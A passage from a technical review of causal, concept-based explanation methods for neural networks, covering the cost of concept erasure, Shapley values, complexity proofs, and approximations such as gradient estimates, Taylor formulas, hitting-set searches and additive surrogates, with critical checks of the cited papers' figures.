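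For example, suppose the concepts are "wall", "sofa" and "table", and each is either present or absent. To find the average effect of "wall", we need to run the network with and without a wall for each of the four combinations of "sofa" and "table", which makes eight runs. In general, if each of *n* concepts can take *k* values, the other *n* − 1 concepts have *k*ⁿ⁻¹ combinations, so each further concept multiplies the number of runs by *k*. With 25 concepts that take two values each, the other 24 have 16,777,216 combinations. With 300 concepts, the other 299 have about 10⁹⁰.

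Reddy and colleagues write that the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of features, but they give it as roughly O(*n*ᵏ), where *n* is the number of features and *k* is the number of values each can take. The formula conflicts with their description because it is exponential in the number of values, not the number of features. For 300 two-valued features, it gives only 300² = 90,000 steps. The base and the exponent are probably swapped, since *k*ⁿ matches both their description and the sum they want to compute. They also propose an approximation that takes on the order of *n*² steps, which would save nothing for two-valued features if the printed formula were correct.

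The averaging is unnecessary if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each concept, and the concepts don't influence one another. The terms for the other concepts are then the same in both averages and cancel out, so the effect of one concept is its own function at *x* minus the same function at *x\**, even if that function is nonlinear. The computation also grows exponentially only if the average must be exact. An analyst can estimate the average from a random sample of combinations, and the precision depends on the sample size and the spread of the outputs.

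### Singles, pairs and all subsets

To explain the decision on a single image, an analyst may need to erase single concepts, pairs of concepts or every possible set. The table shows how many of each there are for the library sizes of LAD, Canizales and colleagues (their largest vocabulary), Interpretable Basis Decomposition and SpLiCE, in that order.

| Concepts (*n*) | Single erasures (*n*) | Pairs (*n*(*n* − 1)/2) | All subsets (2ⁿ) |
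|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 300 | 33,554,432 |
| 300 | 300 | 44,850 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
| 660 | 660 | 217,470 | about 5 × 10¹⁹⁸ |
| 15,000 | 15,000 | 112,492,500 | about 3 × 10⁴⁵¹⁵ |

A computer that can carry out 1,000 erasures per second would take 15 seconds to test each concept in SpLiCE's vocabulary individually and about 31 hours to test every pair. Testing every subset of a set of 25 concepts would take a little over nine hours, and no computer could test every subset of a set of 300.

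Erasing one concept at a time is enough to measure each concept's individual effect. Measuring interactions between two concepts also requires erasing them in pairs. Every subset becomes relevant when interactions can involve any number of concepts and the explanation must account for all those interactions, as exact Shapley values and guaranteed minimal sets do.

For minimal sets, checking even one candidate can take a lot of computation, because the prediction must stay the same no matter which concepts outside the set we erase. For a set of 10 concepts out of 300, there are about 2 × 10⁸⁷ ways to choose which of the other 290 to erase. Canizales and colleagues reduce this to a single run by assuming that restoring an erased concept never turns the original prediction into a different one.

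Trying every candidate set is still infeasible, so one of the search methods stops at pairs. Combined with LEACE, this method found contrastive sets but almost no sufficient ones. This is understandable because a sufficient pair has to preserve the prediction when all the other concepts in the vocabulary are erased.

### Shapley values

Shapley values divide a total among several contributors when their effects interact. They come from game theory, where the contributors are players who share a payoff. To compute them, we add the contributors one at a time, record how much each one increases the total, and average each contributor's increases over all possible orders.

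In the example with the cap at 4, the output is 1 with both concepts erased. Restoring "wall" first adds 3, and restoring "sofa" then adds nothing. In the other order, "sofa" adds 3 and "wall" adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each concept a Shapley value of 1.5, although erasing either one alone had no effect. With the linear head and no cap, "wall" adds 5 and "sofa" adds 3 in either order, so the Shapley values equal the contributions and no averaging is needed.

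Yeh and colleagues apply this idea to concepts in a method called ConceptSHAP. The total they divide is a completeness score η, which measures how much of a network's accuracy remains when it has access only to a given set of concepts:

η = (accuracy with the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (original accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

The importance of concept *i* among *m* concepts is

sum over all sets *S* without *i* of |*S*|! (*m* − |*S*| − 1)! / *m*! × [η(*S* with *i*) − η(*S*)]

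where |*S*| is the number of concepts in *S*. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the concepts in *S* come before *i*. Yeh and colleagues prefer this formula because it is the only one that satisfies four conditions. The importances add up to the total, interchangeable concepts get equal shares, a concept that never changes the score gets 0, and the importances for a weighted sum of two scores are the weighted sums of the separate importances.

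Calculating Shapley values exactly requires η for every subset of concepts. Yeh and colleagues used 53 concepts for a network that recognises 50 kinds of animals, which makes about 9 × 10¹⁵ subsets. Each subset also takes more computation than an erasure. To find the accuracy with a set of concepts, they train a small network that converts concept scores back into activations, and by their definition each subset would need its own network. In practice, they estimate the Shapley values by regression.

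An explanation of a film-review classifier used only four concepts, which have 16 subsets. Their combined completeness score was 0.97, but their published importances (0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141) add up to 0.90. Exact Shapley values would add up to the completeness score, so the difference may come from the estimation.

A Shapley value also measures something different from the average causal effect. Reddy and colleagues point out that computing a causal version of the Shapley value involves setting whole groups of inputs by hand, while computing the average causal effect involves setting only one. In their artificial data, the causal Shapley values had an average error of 0.26, compared with 0.06 for their own method. But they measured both against average causal effects, so some of the larger error comes from the difference in definition.

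### Proofs that the search is hard

A more efficient method might avoid trying every subset. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies how far this is possible for models with yes-or-no inputs. In the paper, a set of inputs is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the output, whatever values the other inputs take. The table gives the paper's results for three kinds of models.

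| Task | Linear classifier | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fewest inputs to flip to change the output | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Check whether a set is sufficient | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient set | Polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count the combinations that give "yes" | #P-complete | Polynomial | #P-complete |

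An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one in polynomial time in every case. For a coNP-complete problem, a proposed counterexample, such as a combination of the other inputs that changes the output, is quick to check. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) calls the sufficiency check NP-complete, presumably because verification software looks for such a counterexample. NP-complete and coNP-complete problems are equivalent in difficulty.

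Finding the smallest sufficient set combines both problems, since it means searching for a set and checking that it works for every combination of the remaining inputs. Problems of this form belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ, and computer scientists believe they would remain hard even with a machine that solved NP problems instantly. For a linear classifier, however, one can rank the inputs by importance and take them from the top until the set is sufficient, as with the contrastive sets above.

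The last row of the table shows that using a linear model does not always make the computation easy. Computing the average effect on a linear classifier's score takes one subtraction, but the exact average of its yes-or-no decision is hard to compute. If all combinations are equally likely, finding that average is the same as counting the combinations that give "yes". Barceló and colleagues show that this count can still be approximated efficiently to any chosen relative precision for linear classifiers, but that under standard assumptions this is impossible for multilayer networks.

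These proofs are about inputs, but the same difficulty arises for concepts if a multilayer network follows the decomposed layer. When the concept vectors are linearly independent, orthogonal erasure can switch each concept's strength between its original value and zero. The later layers then act as a network with one yes-or-no input per concept.

The problem remains hard when some exceptions are allowed. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reviews results for sets that only need to preserve the output with high probability. Finding such a set from which nothing can be removed is NP-hard even for decision trees, where the task takes polynomial time if the set must always preserve the output.

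### How much interaction makes the problem hard

Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, look for the boundary between the easy and hard cases. They study neural additive models, whose output is a sum of small networks:

*F*(*x*) = *b* + sum of *f*(each group of inputs)

In the basic version, each small network receives a single input, so there are no interactions. Earlier work showed that finding the smallest sufficient set in this case requires a number of verification queries that grows only linearly with the size of the problem. In each query, software tries to prove that an output stays the same over a range of inputs. This can be hard, so the total time may not grow linearly.

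Refaeli and colleagues prove that the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard again if the small networks can each receive several inputs, even if the number of inputs has a fixed limit. They prove this for some limit but do not specify it, so the theorem does not establish that interactions between pairs are enough to make the problem this hard.

The number of queries stays linear if the interactions are confined to small separate groups. Two inputs belong to the same group if they appear in the same small network, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. Inputs in different groups never interact, so the groups' effects add up. The same would apply to concepts. If 300 concepts formed 75 separate groups of four, each group would have 16 subsets, and 1,200 erasures would determine the effect of erasing any set. If a chain of interactions connected all 300 concepts, they would form a single group and this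 advantage would be lost, even if each interaction involved only two concepts.

### What hardness means for one trained network

A hardness proof rules out any method that is fast for every network, assuming that standard beliefs about these complexity classes are correct, but a particular trained network may still be easy to explain. The proofs by Barceló and colleagues rely on networks being able to imitate any logical circuit, including circuits that encode very hard puzzles. A classifier trained to recognise ships may be nothing like such a circuit. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest looking for properties that better predict how hard a model is to explain in practice.

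Having few layers is not such a property by itself, because the problems in the table are hard even for networks with a small, fixed number of layers. But under a further assumption, Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the fewest inputs to flip is easier in a restricted kind of network with 6 layers than in one with 36.

Refaeli and colleagues showed that exact answers are sometimes practical. They trained models with small separate groups of inputs on nine datasets, including ones on heart disease and bicycle rentals. Finding a smallest sufficient set took between 40 and 867 seconds on average, depending on the dataset, when each input outside the set could vary by at most 0.1. On the bicycle data, their method solved every case when up to two or three inputs could interact, but often struggled with four when the groups contained up to six inputs. These models were built to limit interactions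 between inputs, whereas an ordinary image classifier might not limit them.

The strongest hardness result also applies only to finding the smallest sufficient set. A minimal set, from which no concept can be removed without losing sufficiency, is easier to find. The procedure starts with all the concepts and tries to drop each in turn, which takes 300 checks for 300 concepts, though each check may still be hard. The set it finds depends on the order in which concepts are tried and can be larger than the smallest one. On the bicycle data, this procedure kept 29.1% of the inputs on average, while the smallest sufficient sets contained 23.5%.

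An analyst can therefore measure the effects of erasing single concepts and pairs in a trained network before deciding whether a larger search is worthwhile. With 300 concepts and 1,000 erasures per second, these measurements take about 45 seconds per image. If the concepts within pairs interact strongly, adding up their single effects will give wrong answers. Weak interactions within pairs are encouraging but don't rule out interactions among larger groups, such as those in the model that responds to an odd number of concepts.

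## Ways to make causal explanation cheaper

An exact causal explanation can require running the network with an enormous number of different sets of concepts erased. Faster methods avoid most of these runs by assuming something about the network, for instance that its output changes smoothly. How much an analyst can trust the result depends on whether the assumption holds for that network, and researchers have tested some assumptions much more thoroughly than others.

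### Estimating every single effect from one gradient

If erasing a concept subtracts the vector *d* from the activation vector, the gradient (rate of change) of the class score gives an estimate of the effect:

drop in score ≈ gradient · *d*

One forward run gives the score and one backward run gives the gradient. Each concept then takes only a dot product, so two runs replace the 660 needed to erase every concept in Zhou and colleagues' library individually. Researchers who study language models call this attribution patching. They use it instead of activation patching, which replaces part of a model's activations with those from another input and reruns the rest of the model.

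The estimate assumes that the score keeps changing at its initial rate until the concept is gone. This is exactly true for a linear head, because the gradient is the class weight vector. In the living room example, the estimate gives the same drops as before, 5 for "wall" and 3 for "sofa". The table shows what happens when a further step is applied to the score of 9.

| Erased | Subtract 4, minimum 0: estimate | Subtract 4, minimum 0: actual | Cap at 4: estimate | Cap at 4: actual |
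|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sofa | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 8 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

In both cases the estimates are right for each concept alone but wrong for the pair. With the minimum of 0, the estimate doesn't account for the output no longer falling once it reaches 0. With the cap, the gradient is zero because a small change to a score of 9 doesn't change the output.

The integrated gradients method reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over many points between the erased activation vector and the original one. Along this path the score rises from 1 to 9, but the output is capped at 4, so the score affects the output for only the first three eighths of the path. "Wall" therefore gets 5 × 3/8 = 1.875 and "sofa" gets 3 × 3/8 = 1.125. These add up to 3, the actual effect of erasing both concepts, although neither number is the effect of erasing one concept alone. The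 number of gradients depends on how many points the analyst chooses, regardless of the number of concepts.

Reddy and colleagues tested integrated gradients, computed with 50 points, against the true average causal effects in artificial data with three inputs. Its average error was 0.11, compared with 0.08 for a method that also uses second derivatives and 0.06 for their own method. Part of this gap comes from indirect effects, which only their method includes. For the one input that affected the outcome only directly, the three errors were almost the same (0.12, 0.11 and 0.10). On data about proteins that influence one another, the average errors were 1.05, 0.71 and 0.22, in the same order. These tests used ordinary inputs instead of concept vectors, and none of the datasets had more than 11 features.

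### Replacing an average over combinations with a mean and a covariance

The average causal effect is harder to estimate than the effect on one image, because it also averages over the values of all the other inputs. Reddy and colleagues approximate this average with a second-order Taylor formula:

E[*f*(*X*) | do(*S*)] ≈ *f*(*μ*) + ½ Tr(*H*Σ)

Here *f* is the network, *X* is the list of inputs and *S* contains the inputs that the analyst sets by hand. *μ* holds the average value of each input after this intervention, and Σ is the inputs' covariance matrix. *H* contains the second derivatives of the output at *μ*, which describe how the function curves. Tr(*H*Σ) is the sum of each second derivative times the matching covariance. The formula has no first-derivative term because the inputs' deviations from their averages average to zero.

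To apply it, the method proceeds as follows:

1. It sets the average of the chosen input to the value of interest.
2. It goes through the inputs that the chosen one influences, in causal order, and recalculates their averages.
3. It leaves all other inputs at their usual averages.
4. It calculates the covariances after the intervention and evaluates the formula.
5. It repeats these steps for the baseline value and subtracts the two results.

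Suppose the output is the strength of "sofa" times the strength of "table", and both concepts have strength 1 in half of the images and both have strength 0 in the rest. The average output is 0.5, but running the network on the average input gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The covariance between the two concepts is 0.25, so the correction adds the missing 0.25.

The formula is exact here because the output has no interactions among more than two inputs. If the output were instead the product of three concepts that appear together in 10% of images and are absent from the rest, the true average would be 0.1, but the formula would give 0.028 because it ignores joint variation among three or more inputs. This omission can matter a lot when the concepts are rare.

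Another problem is that networks such as VGG-16 consist largely of functions like max(0, *x* − 1), whose second derivative is zero everywhere except at the bend. If *x* is 0 in half of the cases and 3 in the other half, the outputs are 0 and 2, with an average of 1. At the average *x* of 1.5, the output is only 0.5, and the correction adds nothing because the second derivative there is zero. For the class scores of these networks, the formula may therefore give little more than the result of running the network once on an average input.

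Even so, for 300 concepts, the formula needs matrices with 90,000 entries instead of an average over about 10⁹⁰ combinations. To avoid calculating all the second derivatives, Reddy and colleagues also try replacing *H* with *J*ᵀ*J*, where *J* is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives. For a network with one output, this requires only one gradient.

This replacement, the Gauss–Newton approximation, normally applies to a sum of squared errors, not to a network's output. When it is applied to the output, the correction can never be negative, even if the function curves downwards. It also adds a correction where none is needed. For the output 2*x*, the second derivative is 0, but the replacement gives 4 and so adds twice the variance of *x*. In an average causal effect, such errors cancel if they are the same for the value of interest and the baseline, but in a nonlinear network they may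 differ.

### Storing the statistics in advance

Calculating the averages and covariances can itself take a long time, especially in a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, because changing an input at one step can affect the inputs at later steps. Reddy and colleagues therefore do this work in advance, using a procedure they call binning. In the offline phase, for each training example, they store the averages and covariances that would result from setting each feature to each value of interest. In the online phase, for a new example, they find the most similar training example and the closest stored value, and put the stored statistics into the formula. This assumes that similar examples have similar statistics.

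The timing tests for binning used three datasets from a flight simulator, on which a recurrent network had to detect anomalies such as a parking brake applied during take-off. The table gives the times in minutes, first without binning and then with it. "Earlier shortcut" is a published approximation of the second-order term.

| Calculation | Parking brake (48 features) | Wrong flap (96 features) | Several brake faults (52 features) |
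|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula | 64.5 → 21.5 | 69.33 → 25.5 | 176 → 73 |
| Earlier shortcut | 20 → 0.13 | 41 → 20 | 91 → 25 |
| Jacobian | 18.5 → 0.004 | 24 → 1 | 48.5 → 3 |

Reddy and colleagues summarise this as a 3- to 10-fold improvement, but only two of the nine comparisons fall in that range. With the full formula, binning was between 2.4 and 3 times as fast. With the Jacobian, it was 16 times as fast on the brake faults, 24 times on the wrong flap and 4,625 times on the parking brake, where the calculation took a quarter of a second. The two brake datasets have similar numbers of features and examples, so size doesn't explain the difference between their speedups.

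The paper doesn't state whether these times include the offline phase. They probably don't, since calculating the statistics for thousands of training examples would take longer than a quarter of a second. In that case, binning saves time only when explaining the same network's decisions on many new examples.

The stored statistics also take up a lot of space. With 300 concepts that can each be present or absent, there are 600 possible interventions, each with 300 averages and 90,000 covariances. That makes about 54 million numbers for one training example and 540 billion for 10,000 examples. To reduce this, Reddy and colleagues cluster similar training examples and store statistics only for the centre of each cluster. They report a slight loss of precision, and in their plots the results are close to the exact calculation in many cases. The loss depends on the number of clusters and on how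 the method measures similarity.

They also propose binning to speed up causal explanations with large sets of concepts. But none of their timings involve image concepts, and Zhou and colleagues' 660 concepts would need covariance matrices 47 times the size of those for the 96 flight features.

For a classifier of single images, calculating the statistics in advance may be a better remedy than binning. An average causal effect depends on the network and the dataset, so the statistics for "wall" are the same for every image. One could calculate them once per concept and value, which comes to 54 million numbers for 300 concepts, without having to look up a similar training example.

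### Checking one erasure instead of all of them

To find sufficient sets, where approximating averages doesn't help, Canizales and colleagues rely on the assumption mentioned earlier that restoring an erased concept never turns the original prediction into a different one. They call this assumption monotonicity.

Under this assumption, it is enough to erase every concept outside the candidate set at once. If that doesn't change the prediction, restoring the concepts one at a time won't change it either, and this can produce any other selection.

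The assumption fails when a concept counts against the prediction. Suppose the living room photograph also shows a stove, which lowers the score for "living room" by 4. The score is then 5, which still beats a rival class's fixed score of 3. Erasing everything except "wall" gives a score of 6, so "wall" passes the single check. But erasing only "sofa" leaves "wall" and "stove", which give a score of 2, so the rival wins and "wall" is not a sufficient set.

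Canizales and colleagues tested how often this happens. For each of ten groups of images, such as pictures of deer that CLIP classified correctly, they took the 50 sets that applied to the most images. They then chose five images per set, restored ten random concepts one after another and checked the prediction each time. The prediction stayed the same in 52.5% to 99.1% of the checks, depending on the group. The lowest rate was for satellite images of rivers that a ResNet-18 mistook for annual crops.

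They conclude that the sets are sufficient in a probabilistic sense. They also argue that the test is strict, because an activation vector with only a few concepts restored is still far from the original. But a single failed check proves that a set is not sufficient for that image. For pictures of cars, 27.8% of the checks failed, so at least 27.8% of the pairs of set and image were not truly sufficient. The real share may be higher, because the test covered only ten of the possible selections for each pair.

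With orthogonal erasure, the assumption may be unnecessary. In these tests, the part of each network above the erased vector appears to be a single linear layer, so the concepts' effects on the class scores add up. An analyst could then check the worst case for a given rival class by restoring only the concepts that favour it. For example, "living room" leads by 3 with "wall" kept, but trails by 1 once "stove" is restored. The networks had ten classes, so checking a set of concepts this way would take nine sums, one for each rival class. This check would not work for LEACE, which calculates a new transformation for each set of concepts, so its effects need not add up.

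Monotonicity matters less for contrastive sets. Canizales and colleagues prove that the single check gives the same minimal contrastive sets whether or not monotonicity holds. If erasing only some of a set's concepts changes the prediction, those concepts form a smaller contrastive set, so the original set was not minimal.

The proof covers the definition, but searching for a minimal set by dropping one concept at a time can still miss a smaller set that works. Suppose erasing A alone or all of A, B and C changes the prediction, but erasing any two of them does not. Starting from all three, the procedure can't drop any concept, because erasing the remaining two would leave the prediction unchanged. It therefore reports all three as minimal, although erasing A is enough.

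### Searching fewer sets

Even when each check takes little compute, there are too many candidate sets to test, so Canizales and colleagues first reduce the vocabulary. They start with about 13,000 common words from image captions and remove near-duplicates and words without a clear meaning, which leaves 1,500. They then rank these by their average strength in the network's activations and keep the top 150 to 300, depending on the network.

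For CLIP on photographs of animals and vehicles, erasing the top 150 concepts changed the prediction for at least 75% of the images with each of three erasure methods. Ranking the words by how often they occur in captions required 650 to reach the same level. Using 150 concepts instead of 650 reduces the number of pairs from 210,925 to 11,175. However, the shorter list may omit a concept that is weak on average but decisive for a few images.

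They then compare three ways of searching. The simplest tries each concept alone and then every pair, skipping any pair that contains a concept already found to work alone. With 300 concepts, this search takes at most 45,151 checks per image, counting the empty set. It misses every explanation that needs three or more concepts.

The second search uses the fact that every sufficient set must share at least one concept with every contrastive set. Otherwise, one could erase the whole contrastive set without touching the sufficient one, and the prediction would have to both change and stay the same. A set that shares a concept with each of several other sets is called a hitting set.

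The search repeatedly proposes the smallest hitting set for the contrastive sets found so far and tests it. In the original living room example, without the stove and with the rival at 3, it works like this:

1. No contrastive sets are known yet, so the search proposes the empty set. With everything erased, the score is 1 and the rival wins, so "wall" and "sofa" together are contrastive. Neither can be dropped.
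2. The next proposal must contain "wall" or "sofa". Keeping "wall" alone gives 6, so it is a sufficient set.
3. Keeping "sofa" alone gives 4, so it is another.
4. Any further proposal would contain one of these two, so the search ends.

With hundreds of concepts, there can be too many sets to list, so Canizales and colleagues stop this search after 250 rounds. The third search tries the sets found for each image by this search on all the other images with the same prediction. For pictures of cars, with orthogonal erasure, sharing sets in this way raised the average number of sufficient sets per image from 42.5 to 547.7, and the average number of contrastive sets from 8.0 to 1,601.7.

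The table shows roughly how long each search took for 700 images. Canizales and colleagues stopped any run after 10 hours.

| Search | Orthogonal erasure | Zeroing a coefficient | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singles and pairs | 1.5 to 2 hours | 1.5 to 2 hours | Nearly 2 hours with 150 concepts |
| Hitting sets | 5 to 10 minutes | 5 to 10 minutes | Often more than 10 hours |
| Sharing between images | 5 hours on average | 2 hours on average | Often unfinished |

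The hitting-set search takes less than a second per image with the first two erasure methods, because these methods can reuse most of their calculations. LEACE has to calculate a new transformation for each new set of concepts. The search through singles and pairs tries the same sets on every image, so it can store and reuse these transformations, but the hitting-set search rarely tries the same set twice.

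The other two searches didn't make up for the lack of sufficient pairs with LEACE. The hitting-set search tends to find contrastive sets first, and it ran out of time before it reached sufficient ones. Sharing between images couldn't help because it starts from that search's results.

Although the searches found thousands of sets, an analyst may need to read only a few. In most of the image groups studied, ten or fewer explanations were enough to include at least one that applied to each image. Sets of one or two concepts tended to apply to more images than larger sets, which Canizales and colleagues take as support for limiting the search to pairs. This comparison can't show what a complete search would find, because one of the searches excludes sets larger than pairs and another stops after 250 rounds.

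An explanation can also apply to many images without being informative. For satellite images of annual crops, "fairy" and "coal" were each among the five most widely applicable explanations of CLIP's predictions. For a VGG-19 network trained on the same dataset, "sea", "smoke" and "dust" each applied to at least 99% of the images in a group. If concepts this different all apply to nearly every image, the test may be too easy to pass, or the concept vectors may share a direction that their names don't describe.

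### Imitating the network with a simpler model

One can train a new model whose effects are easy to calculate instead of searching the original network. *DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) trains a surrogate that imitates the output of an existing classifier. This method requires concepts, training labels and a causal graph that shows which concepts influence which others. Experts can provide the graph, or an algorithm can infer it from data.

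The surrogate first computes one number per concept from the input. A training penalty pushes these numbers to be independent of one another, so that the graph accounts for every link between concepts. The surrogate then follows the arrows of the graph and computes

log-odds of a concept = constant + the concept's own number + sum of (weight × log-odds of each cause)

Log-odds convert a probability into a number that can take any positive or negative value. The surrogate estimates the original classifier's output with a similar sum that leaves out the concept's own number.

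All of this takes one forward pass. To find a concept's effect, Moreira and colleagues set it to "present" or "absent" and recalculate the output. If the other concepts stay fixed, the effects add up on the log-odds scale, so the weights alone give the effect of any combination. They call the result a total effect, but they describe holding the other concepts' predictions fixed, which would make it a direct effect.

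The surrogate was tested on a classifier that recognises warblers in photographs of birds and on one that detects fraudulent purchases. Its fidelity was measured as 1 minus the average absolute difference between its outputs and the classifier's.

| Model | Warblers | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate with the same weights for every input | 94.3% | 96.6% |
| Surrogate with weights that vary by input | 98.8% | 99.3% |
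| Concept bottleneck model trained to imitate the classifier | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Ordinary network trained to imitate the classifier | 96.3% | 97.9% |

The surrogate with varying weights scores highest partly because one of its inputs is the original classifier's output. A model that copied this input would have a fidelity of 100% without explaining anything. A high score is also easy to reach because only about 13% of the birds are warblers. If the classifier gave 1 to every warbler and 0 to every other bird, a surrogate that always output 0 would score about 87%.

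A surrogate could closely match the classifier's predictions on ordinary inputs and still respond differently to interventions. Suppose the classifier recognises warblers by their beaks, and birds with such beaks usually have yellow breasts. A surrogate that relies on the yellow breast could match almost every prediction, but changing the breast colour would affect only the surrogate. Detecting this would require erasing concepts in the original network and comparing the effects with those in the surrogate.

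Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a complete set of concepts is a strong assumption, and the large residuals in Zhou and colleagues' decompositions support this.

### Training effects to add up

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trains for additive effects directly. Its method, CCW-Net, keeps an existing network up to its last hidden layer and replaces the rest with a new encoder and an attention layer. The encoder produces one vector per named concept and is trained to make that vector close to zero when the concept is absent. The attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors to produce the output.

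This architecture alone doesn't make the effects add up, because changing one concept's vector also changes the weights of the others in the average. Rountree and colleagues therefore penalise the network whenever the two sides of this equation differ:

output with all concepts − output with none = sum over concepts of (output with that concept alone − output with none)

In the living room example with the cap at 4, the output is 1 with both concepts erased and 4 with both present, so the left-hand side is 3. "Wall" or "sofa" alone also raises the output from 1 to 4, so the right-hand side is 3 + 3 = 6. The penalty is the squared gap, (6 − 3)² = 9. Without the cap, both sides are 8 and the penalty is 0.

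If training succeeds for every combination, one run per concept replaces a search through all subsets. But the equation compares only single concepts with the full set. With three concepts, the interaction between A and B could be 1 and the interaction between A and C could be −1. These would cancel in the full set, so the penalty would be 0, even though the combined effect of A and B would differ from the sum of their separate effects.

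Two further penalties require absent concepts to have no effect and the present concepts, together, to produce the correct output. An optional penalty prevents a single concept from accounting for the whole effect when several are present.

Rountree and colleagues evaluate the result by measuring how much of the total effect on the output comes from concepts that are present. In a flight simulator, one aircraft had to follow another, and the concepts were "lead pursuit", "lag pursuit", "climb" and "dive". Concepts that were present accounted for 94.5% of the effect with the penalties and 88.1% without them. For an earlier network of a similar kind, the figure was 50.0%, the share expected if the effect were spread evenly, since two of the four concepts are always present.

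In a driving game with the concepts "left", "right" and "straight", the penalties made little difference (89.8% compared with 87.5%). Exactly one of these concepts is present at a time, so there is hardly anything to add up. The earlier network reached only 33.1%, but it imitated the original driving policy much more closely, with an average squared error of 0.0015 compared with 0.042 for CCW-Net.

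These percentages show which concepts carry the effect but not whether their effects add up, so they are only indirect evidence of a saving. They also depend on accurate labels. In separate tests on the flight task, making 10% of the concept labels wrong reduced the share from 97.3% to 71.6%, although the network still predicted the concepts almost as accurately as before.

Rountree and colleagues also tested CCW-Net on bird photographs with 112 concepts. Concepts that were present accounted for 91.3% of the effect, compared with 41.6% in a concept bottleneck model. They trained this version of CCW-Net without the penalties, so the result is evidence for the architecture but not for the training for additive effects, which they tried only on the flight and driving tasks.
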